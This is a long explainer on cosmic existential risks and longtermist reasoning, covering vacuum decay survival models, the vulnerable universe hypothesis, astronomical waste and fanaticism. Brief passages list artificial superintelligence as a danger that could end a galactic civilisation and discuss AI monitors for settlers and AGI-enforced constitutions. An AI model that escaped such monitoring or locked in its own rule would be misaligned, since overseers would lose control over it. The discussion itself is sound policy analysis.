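| Danger | Possible | Would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
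| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Social collapse or loss of values | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

If the ten dangers were independent, these figures would imply a 99.6% chance that at least one is both possible and deadly. But in a 2026 sequel, Stone says his estimate of the chance that any such danger is real varies from day to day between 20% and 70%. The table's figures are rough guesses. He gave most of the speculative physics the same 10%, and says 1% would be more conservative. His 50% for vacuum decay is the chance that our vacuum is metastable, and doesn't account for how hard the decay would be to trigger. Social collapse seems out of place in the table, because a collapse in one star system need not spread to the others.

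Settlers might be able to fight the two dangers that contribute most, machines and superintelligence. Stone thinks attackers would win in the end because there is always a more powerful weapon. Some of his readers expect defenders to have the advantage, partly because distant targets can dodge. A laser crew ten light years away sees its target as it was ten years ago, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of those 20 years would end up about 630,000 km from where the crew expected it. Planets can't dodge, but people who feared an attack could move into habitats that can.

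A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future* argued that if settlements share a government and keep backups of one another, they can rebuild whatever an attacker destroys. Stone replied that he knew of no defence against vacuum decay. His argument is strongest on this point, since a bubble would destroy the settlements along with anyone who could rebuild them.

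### What a hundred billion star systems add up to

Suppose that N star systems each have a chance p per century of triggering a catastrophe that nobody can stop. If p is tiny and the systems act independently, the chance that the civilisation lasts T centuries is

P = e^(−NpT)

Nobody has a way to measure p, so the value used here, 10⁻¹⁵ per century, is only an example. With a single system at that risk, the expected wait for a catastrophe is 10¹⁷ years, long after the stars have died. With 10¹¹ systems, roughly one for each star in a large galaxy, the total risk is 10⁻⁴ per century and the expected wait falls to a million years. The chance of lasting ten million years is about one in 22,000. To have an even chance of lasting the 10¹³ years for which the smallest stars burn, the civilisation would need to reduce p to about 7 × 10⁻²³.

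Toby Ord, in a comment on Stone's post, combined this effect with the benefit of backups. He imagined that each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle the dead planets unless all of them fail in the same century. With k planets, the risk to the whole civilisation per century is then roughly

0.1^k + k × 10⁻⁶

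The risk per century is 10% for one planet and 1% for two. It is lowest, at about seven in a million, with six planets. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk rises to 63%. Ord invented the numbers, but the pattern would be similar with others, because a few backups are enough while the danger from dissenters and accidents keeps growing.

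The risk grows with the number of independent decision-makers, which is not necessarily the number of people. Ord doubts that doubling the population of a well-governed star system would double the chance that someone there triggers vacuum decay, because a government can restrain its most reckless citizens. But doubling the number of separate governments might well double the chance, since any one of them could decide not to restrain its citizens.

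### When a small risk stays small

Stone also argues that any chance above zero will approach 100% given enough time. This is true if the hazard rate stays constant, as in the example with 10¹¹ systems. But if h₁ is the risk in the first century, h₂ the risk in the second for a civilisation that has survived the first, and so on, the chance of surviving for ever is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

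As long as no century is certain to be fatal, this product is above zero whenever the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first century and halves in each later one. The risks then add up to 2%, and the civilisation has about a 98% chance of lasting for ever, even though no century is completely safe.

However, catastrophe is still certain eventually if the risk falls too slowly. For example, if the risk in each century is 1% divided by the number of the century, the sum of the risks grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the civilisation would still have about a 77% chance of lasting 10¹³ years. Catastrophe is certain only over infinite time, which may not matter much because the civilisation will run out of stars first.

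Expansion makes the total risk harder to reduce. Settlers who spread in every direction at a steady speed fill a volume that grows as the cube of time, t³, so the risk per system would have to fall faster than 1/t⁴ for the total risk to fall faster than 1/t. No civilisation could sustain that for long by passing better laws, but it wouldn't have to, because the reachable universe contains a finite number of galaxies.

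In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will also have carried groups of galaxies beyond each other's horizons. Distant settlements will then be backups even against vacuum decay, because decay that starts in one group will never reach the others. But to have an even chance of reaching that time without triggering it, the whole civilisation would have to keep its total risk below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per century.

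The risk may also be exactly zero, in which case even 10¹¹ attempts would all fail. *Destroying the universe* estimates a 75% chance that even an advanced civilisation could not trigger vacuum decay on purpose. If that is right, settling more stars can never raise the chance of someone doing so above 25%. A 25% risk is still enormous, but it is the chance that the laws of physics allow deliberate vacuum decay, so it does not grow towards certainty with time.

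### Why anyone would do it

An accident with the Higgs field looks very unlikely, but unknown physics could make accidents more likely, and settlers in 10¹¹ systems would run many experiments. Without an accident, a catastrophe would require someone who wants to destroy everything, or is at least willing to threaten it.

Threats are dangerous even if the people making them would rather live. Blackmail works only if the victims believe the threat, so a blackmailer has a reason to build a device that goes off automatically if the victims refuse. Two blackmailers who both did this could destroy everything without either wanting to. Threats of retaliation also don't deter people who want to die. *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), by the philosopher Émile Torres (then writing as Phil Torres), raises the possibility of a suicidal cult using a particle accelerator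 to destroy the universe.

Stone thinks the most likely motive is compassion. Someone who learned of terrible suffering across a galaxy, and saw no other way to stop it, might decide to end everything. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a similar case, in which a ruler has a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before they die naturally, so if reducing suffering were all that mattered, the ruler ought to use the weapon. Philosophers call this ruler the "benevolent world-exploder". Smart meant the case as an objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should simply minimise suffering, and most people find the conclusion monstrous.

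Most people who give priority to reducing suffering would also refuse to use such a weapon, but a small minority could be enough. If one star system in a million produced someone with both the wish and the means to use it, a galaxy of 10¹¹ systems would produce 100,000 such people.

Stone concludes that any plan to prevent galactic catastrophes must also prevent suffering on that scale. This makes sense, because preventing such suffering would remove the best reason for causing a catastrophe. He also suggests that there could be a "back door" for ending everything if the plan failed and left a galaxy in permanent misery. This seems unwise, because the back door would be a ready-made weapon that would interest blackmailers and cults as much as people acting from compassion.

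### How much would survive

Even if someone triggered vacuum decay, it might not destroy everything. *Destroying the universe* uses a simple model to estimate how much would be left. The model measures distance on a grid that expands with space, and its unit is the farthest that light leaving home now can ever travel. Settlers spread from home at the speed of light. Decay starts in some galaxies, scattered at random, as soon as the settlers arrive. The expected number of these galaxies in the reachable region is n.

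Suppose that one of these trigger galaxies is a distance d from home. By the time its bubble starts, the settlers have used up d of the one unit that light can ever travel, so the bubble can cover only the remaining 1 − d. It reaches another galaxy, a distance s away, only if

d + s ≤ 1

The points that meet this condition form an ellipsoid, a shape like a rugby ball, with home at one focus and the threatened galaxy at the other. If the threatened galaxy is a distance r from home, the ellipsoid is 1 unit long and √(1 − r²) wide. Its volume is (π/6)(1 − r²), compared with 4π/3 for the whole reachable region, so it takes up a fraction (1 − r²)/8 of that region. The galaxy survives if the ellipsoid contains no triggers at all, which has a probability of

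P(r) = e^(−n(1 − r²)/8)

A galaxy at the edge, where r = 1, always survives, because a bubble that starts behind the settlers moves at the same speed as they do and can never catch up. Home has the worst chances of all. The average over all the galaxies is

3 ∫₀¹ r² e^(−n(1 − r²)/8) dr

When n is large, only galaxies near the edge contribute much, and the average approaches 12/n.

| Expected triggers (n) | Chance that home survives | Average share of galaxies that survive |
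|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 95% |
| 10 | 29% | 64% |
| 100 | about 4 in a million | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | 1.2% |

The share of galaxies that survive falls only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number that trigger decay. The chance that home survives falls much faster. If a fraction f of all galaxies trigger decay, and n is large enough for the approximation to hold, about 12/f galaxies survive. For example, if one in a million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies triggered decay, about 12 million would survive.

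All this depends on the settlers keeping up with light. If they travel more slowly, bubbles can overtake them, and even the outermost settled galaxies are within reach of triggers behind them. Suppose that the settlers move at a fraction β of light speed, and that m is the expected number of triggers among the galaxies they settle. The same geometry gives the outermost galaxies, which are the safest, a chance of surviving of about

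e^(−m(1 − β²)/(16β²))

when β is close to 1. At 90% of light speed and with 1,000 triggers, this is less than one in a million. Settlers moving at light speed would have kept 1.2% of all their galaxies. Survival now falls exponentially with the number of triggers, because no settlers are out of reach.

Slower settlers have a better chance if each galaxy takes a long time to trigger decay after they arrive. Space expands during the delay, so the bubble covers less of the grid. If H is the rate at which space expands and τ is the delay, the settlers at the frontier stay ahead of the bubble as long as β, their speed as a fraction of light speed, is greater than e^(−Hτ). With constant dark energy, settlers moving at 99% of light speed would need a delay of at least 174 million years. At 80% they would need 3.9 billion years, and at 50% about 12 billion. If a galaxy could trigger decay within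 100,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross a large one, the settlers would have to travel at 99.9994% of light speed, which is much closer to light speed than any plan for intergalactic probes proposes.

The model also assumes that the triggers are independent, and it predicts that settlers would keep far more of their galaxies on average if they all succeeded or failed together. With an average of 100 triggers, light-speed settlers keep 11.5% of their galaxies if every possible future has about 100. If there is instead a 1% chance of 10,000 triggers and a 99% chance of none, perhaps because everyone follows the same rules and the rules either work or don't, the settlers keep about 99% on average.

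### From a vulnerable world to a vulnerable universe

Stone's argument resembles an older one about Earth. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom suggests that there may be some level of technology at which civilisation is almost certain to suffer devastation by default. For example, home biology kits could become so good that anyone with basic training could kill millions, or a new weapon could give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, so that even peaceful countries feel pressure to attack.

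Bostrom uses "default" to describe a world much like ours, where the police cannot reliably stop people before they act and no authority can make all countries cooperate. Leaving that condition would take much more preventive policing and much stronger global government. He does not claim to have shown that the world is vulnerable in this way. According to LessWrong's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom introduced the idea in 2019, but Bertrand Russell arguably expressed an early version in a 1945 speech to the House of Lords about the atomic bomb.

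A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog later named Stone's version the vulnerable universe hypothesis. The same problem is harder in space, because no police force can travel faster than light. Torres gives the example of the proposed planet Gliese 581 d, 20.4 light years away. A government on Earth could punish a crime there but not prevent it, because a ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years to get there, and Earth would wait another 20 to hear that it had arrived.

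The controls would therefore have to be in place from the beginning. Stone thinks they would need to spread with the settlers or ahead of them, and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. They would require knowledge of every route to a galactic catastrophe, surveillance to detect anyone taking one, and the power to stop them. He observes that this is close to a description of God, and that it might take a superintelligence to achieve this. He would ban interstellar travel until someone has solved the problem.

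Several readers found this too pessimistic. They expect very capable AI systems to arrive long before large-scale interstellar settlement, which would leave time to plan, and they suggest sending AI monitors with the settlers. This is a sensible answer to the objection that nobody could enforce a law between the stars, but it requires that people learn to make such systems trustworthy and that nobody leaves before then. The second requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds, since later, faster ships could probably overtake early settlers.

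### Limiting power, differences or numbers

In his 2026 sequel, Stone looks for less drastic remedies. He argues that catastrophe becomes inevitable only if settlers are powerful enough to cause one, different enough to make their own choices, and numerous. Removing any one of these conditions would be enough to stop catastrophe from being inevitable.

Limiting power might mean capping how much energy and matter each settlement can control. A stronger authority could enforce the cap, or neighbours could agree to act together against anyone who exceeded it. But settlements could pool their resources, and an authority strong enough to stop them could itself become the greatest danger. A cap on energy would also do little to prevent decay in the Higgs field, because triggering it would take only a small amount of energy, and the hard part is getting that energy into the right form.

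Watching for machines that could do this seems more promising, at least if the Higgs field is the only worry. An accelerator far longer than the distance to the Moon is hard to hide and has few innocent uses. One of Stone's readers proposed a monitor that looks only for dangerous projects, instantly deletes everything else it sees, and can raise an alarm but cannot act. People would lose very little freedom under such a monitor. Stone's later list also includes ideas so contagious and harmful that they could ruin a civilisation. People would lose much more freedom in guarding against those, because somebody would have to monitor what they say to each other.

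Stone's second remedy is to keep settlers from diverging. For example, every star system could run on the same AI system and receive regular updates from a central authority. Bad luck in different places would then be correlated, which greatly improved the average outcome in the survival model. But a flaw in the shared system or a bad update would affect every star system. Updates would also take 2.5 million years to reach even the Andromeda galaxy, one of our nearest large neighbours.

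The remaining option is to have fewer independent settlers. Machines could collect energy from other stars without anybody living there. Ord suggests that people could live contentedly with simple technology, or in virtual worlds where they could not affect anything outside. A civilisation could use most of the reachable universe this way. But people in such a virtual world would depend completely on whoever ran the machines, and it is hard to see why they should trust an arrangement they could never change or leave, even if it turned out badly.

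Stone thinks one of the best reasons to worry less is that advanced civilisations might come to agree about morality. If there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover, settlers might all independently decide not to risk destroying everyone else, even if they agreed about nothing else.

Agreement is a weak defence on its own. If 99.9999% of 10¹¹ star systems agreed, 100,000 still wouldn't. Agreement also wouldn't prevent accidents, and it could make matters worse if civilisations came to agree with Smart's world-exploder. It would be more useful alongside monitoring, which is much easier when very few try to evade it.

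### Whether expansion would lead to war

Before Stone's post, Torres had argued in Nautilus that settling space might increase the risk of human extinction, because settlers would grow apart. Natural selection and deliberate changes to bodies and brains would turn them into different species. Their languages and values would also diverge, until some groups might doubt that others were conscious.

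Groups that don't understand each other have trouble trusting each other. If one builds defences, its neighbour may take these for preparations to attack and arm itself, which seems to confirm the first group's fears. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if both sides want peace. On Earth, a state can keep the peace between individuals, and the threat of retaliation may deter states from attacking each other. Torres doubts that either would work in space, because a cosmic government would respond too slowly and a victim with so many possible attackers might never learn whom to punish.

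In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Milan Ćirković replied that interstellar war makes little sense. Attackers would have to carry everything across light years, while defenders would be close to their supplies and could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Anyone who wanted more resources could go to one of the billions of undefended stars instead. Aggression also has roots in natural selection, and Ćirković expects beings who no longer reproduce or compete as animals do to leave much of it behind.

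Ćirković has the better case on ordinary war. Torres's argument requires conflict to be so tempting that distance hardly matters, yet it also relies on distance to make government impossible. Ćirković's hope that our descendants will be peaceful is less secure, because two groups could have incompatible goals without having inherited any instinct to fight, and under Torres's security dilemma fear alone can lead to conflict.

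Ćirković also dismisses the idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling all the stars of the Milky Way apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy in the mass of more than 3,000 Suns. That is a good reason not to fear a bomb of that size, but it does not apply to vacuum decay, which supplies its own energy. He is right that whether our vacuum is metastable is speculative, but that is no reason to leave vacuum decay out.

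For risks as small as vacuum decay, he recommends comparing them with the natural risk from asteroids, as some people at the collider laboratories did. He puts the asteroid risk at about 10⁻⁸ per year. This test fails badly for a danger that spreads, whatever its merits for a single planet. If 10¹¹ star systems each accepted a 10⁻⁸ chance per year of causing an event that would by itself destroy the galaxy, we should expect about a thousand such events every year.

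Ćirković's moral objection is harder to answer. People on Earth will also become more diverse as they gain the freedom and technology to change themselves. If the danger of diversity justifies keeping everyone out of space, it seems to justify suppressing diversity on Earth too. He finds this repugnant, and blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. The objection also applies to Stone's idea of preventing settlers from growing apart. It is much weaker against a ban on one kind of machine, which would leave people free to differ in almost every other way.

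The possibility of aliens weakens the case for staying at home. Torres assumes there are no other advanced civilisations. Ćirković points out that if there are, they can settle the galaxy whether or not we do, and we would be an easy target on a single planet. Stone argues that aliens could trigger vacuum decay too, so if they exist, a civilisation lasting billions of years may be impossible whatever we decide. Our own restraint would achieve little if every alien civilisation could easily trigger decay, and it matters most if we are alone or if decay is so difficult that few ever manage it.

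*The Case Against The Stars*, a book-length critique of space settlement, argues for a delay rather than a permanent ban. Its precautionary argument is that we should not take a step now if it is practically irreversible, it carries a real risk of catastrophe, we cannot yet reliably prevent that catastrophe, and we could take the step later without losing comparable benefits. The book is mainly about preventing suffering on an enormous scale, but the same reasoning applies to vacuum decay. It objects to independent colonies that can go on expanding, and to probes that copy themselves or seed planets with life. It objects less to settlement within the solar system, which it considers easier to govern.

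Waiting on a single planet could itself be fatal. At Ord's illustrative risk of 10% per century, a civilisation confined to the Earth would have only about a 35% chance of lasting a thousand years. But in the same model, six planets give nearly all the protection that backups can provide. Signals cross the solar system in hours, so a few settlements there could supervise each other as settlements around different stars could not. They would still share some dangers, such as a nearby supernova, but those are rare enough to leave plenty of time to work out what rules the first interstellar settlers should take with them.

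## How longtermists weigh remote cosmic hazards

Delaying space settlement to work out rules for settlers wastes the energy that stars release in the meantime. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives such a delay would lose. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large grouping of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, each able to support ten billion people. On those figures, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If settlers instead used the stars to power computers running simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

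### Why safety matters more than speed

Bostrom concluded that avoiding catastrophe matters more than settling space as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause would last for years or decades. A delay would therefore lose a tiny share of the future, while a catastrophe could lose all of it.

Suppose that the available resources run down evenly over T years, so that a delay of d years loses a share d/T. If P is the chance that a civilisation survives to use them, and waiting raises that chance by ΔP, then waiting is worthwhile when roughly

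ΔP/P > d/T

If T is a billion years and P is close to 1, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, close to Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years". Ord more recently estimated that the reachable universe loses one part in five billion of its volume each year, which raises the figure to 50 million years.

The same rule applies to pausing settlement while physicists find out whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay. A thousand-year pause would lose two ten-millionths of the reachable universe. Unrestricted settlement might have a 1% chance of ending everything. In that case, the pause would make up for the lost territory if it had at least a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing the disaster.

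Wasted starlight is probably the smaller loss from a pause, though. If staying in one planetary system added even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per century, the added risk over a thousand years would be fifty times as bad as the lost resources. To be worthwhile, the pause would then need about a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing the cosmic disaster. It might also have no natural end, since nobody knows how to test physics at the energies that matter.

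Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting it as a loss when possible future people never exist. Some people think our duties are mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, he says, extinction would be bad because it would take about 40 years from each person alive, a terrible disaster but comparable to other human tragedies such as poverty and disease. Speed also matters more on this view, because people alive today can enjoy the benefits of settlement only if technology arrives in time to keep them alive. A thousand-year pause would probably deprive nearly all of them of that chance.

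### A worked comparison

Even if waiting is cheap, it may not be worth working on vacuum decay now. The expected gain from such work, as a share of the future's value, is

gain = a × b × c × s

where a is the chance that someone could trigger decay, b the chance that someone would if they could, c the chance that work done now prevents it, and s the share of the future's value that this saves. The central value for a, 10%, is near the figure implied by the survey of physicists, and its upper value is the forum estimate of 25%. The values of s reflect how much settlers might lose to the bubbles, which depends mostly on how fast they travel. The values of b and c are guesses, with c describing a small research programme.

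| Factor | Central value | Low and high values | Gain if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: someone could | 10% | 1% to 25% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| b: someone would | 50% | 5% to 100% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| c: work now prevents it | 1 in a million | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| s: share of value saved | 50% | 5% to 100% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The central values give a gain of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Moving a, b and s together from their lowest to their highest values changes the result by a factor of 10,000, but c alone changes it by a factor of a billion. Better estimates of whether vacuum decay is possible would therefore do little to help decide whether to work on it now.

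There are good reasons to think c is small. Researchers would have to find out which machines are dangerous, and somebody would have to turn their findings into a rule. That rule would have to reach settlers who may not leave for centuries, and stay in force for as long as anyone could build the machines. Even then, the work makes a difference only if nobody would have done it later, and later physicists will probably be much better at it.

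If engineered pandemics have a 1% chance of ending civilisation this century, and a programme of the same size removes one ten-thousandth of that risk, its gain is 10⁻⁶, or 40 times that of the work on vacuum decay. For the work on vacuum decay to match it, c would have to be 4 × 10⁻⁵. The numbers are invented, but work on the nearer risk has a real advantage because it can't be postponed until after a pandemic has killed everyone.

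The possibility of vacuum decay also only slightly weakens the case for preventing nearer disasters. On the central values, it reduces the expected value of surviving them by a × b × s, or 2.5%.

### Whether continuing risk makes the future less valuable

Even a gain of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, multiplied by the 10³⁰ lives that settled stars might support in a single century, comes to 2.5 × 10²² lives, which makes almost any way of helping people today look trivial. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this reasoning overlooks the other dangers that survivors would still face.

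In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four times as much as a single century if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1% per century.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, which counts this century and everything that might follow, so the gain is

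fr × v/r = fv

Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one extra century, whether that risk was 20% or 2%, because two effects cancel out. When risk is high, there is more to remove, but the survivors are also more likely to die of something else soon afterwards.

Space settlement could make later centuries far more valuable. Thorstad considers a case where value grows as the cube of time, as the volume of settled space might. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 60 times the value of the present century if risk stays at 20% per century, and about 75 million times if it stays at 0.2%. Growth therefore raises the value of reducing risk much more when risk is already low.

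Longtermists who think risk is high often reply that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. We have only recently gained the power to destroy ourselves, and if we learn to control it, the danger will fall. If the perilous period lasts N centuries and the risk per century afterwards is q, the gain becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the 20% risk lasts ten centuries, the same reduction is worth only 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, 0.1.

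Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so soon or by so much. Humanity may become wiser, but he finds no detailed account of how greater wisdom would make it thousands of times safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, but his model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about new technology. Settling space would protect people from asteroids, but asteroids are a small part of the risk. It would take many millennia for settlements to spread far enough apart to protect them from engineered diseases or hostile AI.

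Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the perils, for example if one capable system were put in charge of preventing catastrophes. For people who expect superintelligence, this possibility may be the main reason to hope for a safe future.

Cosmic hazards enter this model through q. If the combined risk were 10⁻⁴ per century, as in the earlier example of 10¹¹ star systems, and every century had the same value, the safe era would be worth about 10,000 centuries. A rule that permanently halved the risk would double that value, whereas preventing a single disaster would add very little. Work on vacuum decay is therefore most valuable if its effects last, but Thorstad doubts that anything we do now could reduce risk in the very distant future.

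A reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, questions how high the constant risk is. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% per year, but another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at 0.1% and 10,000 at 0.01%. Someone who finds both risks equally credible should expect humanity to last 5,500 years, whereas averaging the risks first would give only about 1,800.

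More generally, the reply quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they won't. A reasonable chance of a very safe future would provide most of the expected value. Thorstad (2024) answers in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that correcting common errors, such as ignoring other risks, still leaves the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates.

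### Whether our influence would last

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, has modelled how our influence might fade. In simplified form, his estimate of the value of work done now is

p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the work changes the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years, V(t) is the value of having a civilisation at time t, and r is the yearly rate of events after which the work no longer makes any difference. Such an event could be a later catastrophe, such as vacuum decay, or the rise of another civilisation that would have replaced ours anyway.

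Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health in poor countries. He deliberately assumes a very low probability, 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, that the existential-risk spending makes the difference to whether humanity survives, and he assumes that settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Reducing existential risk then does more good if events that would later cancel that difference happen less than about once in 7,400 years. If humanity never leaves the solar system, they have to be rarer than once in about 80 million years.

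These results are very sensitive to r. When value grows as the cube of time, the integral is proportional to 1/r⁴, so making these events ten times rarer multiplies the value by 10,000. At one event per 100,000 years, nearly all the value comes within the next one or two million years. Tarsney therefore suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

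His model also helps explain why c might be tiny. If successors have a one in 10,000 chance each year of abandoning a rule against dangerous machines, the rule has only about a 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of lasting a million years. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the rule has a 37% chance of lasting that long. Tarsney thinks that ensuring a civilisation's survival is likely to have a more lasting effect than changing its institutions or values, because others could easily reverse those changes or might have made them later anyway. This is another reason to favour work on nearer extinction risks over writing rules for distant settlers.

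When Tarsney allows for uncertainty about his numbers, the case for longtermism becomes much stronger, because even a small chance of a stable, settled future adds enormous value. But the result may then rest on a combination of assumptions with a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁸.

### Whether tiny chances should decide

Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of enormous value decide what to do. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. Each further swap he offers multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Each swap looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them she has a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰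 years, and she almost certainly dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call a person reckless if they take every swap that makes a prize vastly larger but slightly less probable. Ordinary expected-value reasoning requires taking every such swap if there is no upper limit to how valuable extra life can be. A person who at some point refuses one, to avoid the tiny loss of probability, is timid. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

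Timidity has strange consequences. If total value has an upper limit, for example, the value of adding more happy lives depends on how many exist already. Whether to prevent vacuum decay here could then depend on how many happy aliens once lived in a galaxy we can never visit. Recklessness leads to problems with a gamble that has a 1/2 chance of yielding 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of yielding 4, a 1/8 chance of yielding 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble therefore seems better than any outcome it can yield, and a winner would always want to exchange the prize for another try.

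Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism, partly because for people who reject it, what they should do may depend on remote events they cannot affect. Jeffrey Sanford Russell replies that the general principles behind such arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism too, though more limited versions of them do better. Another response is to treat expected value as a tool for ordinary stakes and stop relying on it when the numbers become enormous.

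If c is one in a million, the chance that work on vacuum decay makes a difference is a × b × c, or one in 20 million. That is not an extreme case, since people wear seat belts on short drives against risks of roughly that size. But at the low end of the range for c, the chance is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and we have no evidence about which end is closer to the truth. It seems reasonable not to let a calculation override every other concern when its answer depends almost entirely on a guess.

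### Infinite value from new universes

The possibility of making new universes causes worse problems. If one successful seed led to infinitely many happy lives, any chance of success above zero would have infinite expected value. A one-in-10³⁰ chance would have the same expected value as a 50% chance, so longtermists could not use the usual calculation to tell a hopeless project from a promising one.

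Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who is reckless about finite amounts will also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Under one further assumption, such a person would try to raise the probability of the infinite reward and ignore everything else. Preventing vacuum decay would then matter mainly because it leaves more time to make universes.

In practice, this might not change much. Bostrom suggests that the best way to achieve an infinite good may be to help civilisation survive and flourish, which is also a good way to achieve large finite goods. But this works only if people agree that the infinite result would be good. Tomasik fears the suffering in new universes, so for him a civilisation more likely to create them is more dangerous.

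Thorstad points out that humans can reach only a finite amount of space, which might rule out infinite value. This argument doesn't apply to new universes, which would supply their own space. His other point, that theories of how to choose between infinite outcomes are unsettled, is a better reason for caution. Until philosophers have a theory that can compare two projects of infinite value, the prospect of infinite value gives little guidance about either.

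### If we are simulated

Tomasik has also argued that the simulation argument weakens the case for focusing on the far future. If most people in our position live in short-lived simulations, most of them have no distant future to influence. But they can still help the people around them, and if a person's copies all reason alike, they will all make the same choice.

Suppose the future has room for 10³⁰ lives and work done now increases its value by 10⁻⁸ of the total, equivalent to 10²² lives. Without simulations, that work does 10¹⁹ times as much good as saving 1,000 lives today. Now suppose our descendants use one millionth of their capacity to re-create our time, with ten billion people in each simulation. That makes 10¹⁴ simulations. If someone in our position chooses to save 1,000 lives, so do all the copies, and together they save 10¹⁷. Working for the far future still does more good,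 but only by a factor of 100,000.

A larger future doesn't restore the advantage, because it would also have room for more simulations. If M is the number of lives in the future, g the share of its capacity spent on re-creating our time, m the number of people in each simulation, δ the share of value that far-future work adds and k the number of lives that short-term work saves, the far future wins by a factor of

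δM ÷ (k × gM/m) = δm/(kg)

and M cancels out.

Tomasik's argument depends heavily on counting what all the copies do. Someone who counts only their own effects, and who thinks there is a 20% chance that they are simulated, still has an 80% chance of being able to influence the real future, so the advantage of far-future work falls by only a fifth. Even with the copies counted, Tomasik's rough estimate favoured the far future by several orders of magnitude. His argument gives no reason to prefer one far-future project to another, so it doesn't affect the comparison between vacuum decay and pandemics.

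### Leaving it to superintelligence

Despite his warnings about interstellar settlement, Stone doesn't recommend working out the solution now. He expects any present plan to be very bad, and thinks a superintelligence would replace it if people learned to make such systems trustworthy. On this view, people worried about vacuum decay can help most by working on AI safety. A superintelligence could probably learn the relevant physics much faster than we could, and it would still have time to act before the first settlers reached many stars.

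Leaving the problem to a future superintelligence works only if the important choices are still open by then. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that they will be. It puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid improvement of AI by AI, begins within ten years at more than one in three. Several ways of locking in the future could then arrive in quick succession.

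One possibility is an institution enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Its founders would write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and give the AGI the power to do so. They would also store copies of the original AGI in several places. These copies could check that the working systems still followed the constitution as they learned and changed. Human institutions change partly because their members die and successors reinterpret the rules, but this one might last indefinitely.

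Settlement could have a similar effect. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them, and the original division would shape everything that followed. A constitution that let each owner build any machine might leave nobody able to stop a dangerous one later. Permanent rules could also be too strict, for example by banning settlement because of a danger that turned out not to exist.

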